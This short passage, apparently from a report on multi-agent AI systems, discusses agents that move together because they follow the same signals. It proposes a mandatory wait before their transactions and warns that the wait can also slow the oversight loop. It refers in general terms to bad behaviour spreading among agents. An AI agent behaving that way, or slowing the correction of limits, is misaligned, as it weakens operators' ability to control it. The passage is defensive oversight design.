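For agents that swing together because they follow the same signals, the report suggests a compulsory wait between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give others time to respond. This should help if it slows the spread of bad behaviour more than it slows the correction. But if agents must also wait before acting on a new limit, that adds to the delay in the oversight loop, so an operator should measure the loop again after introducing the wait.
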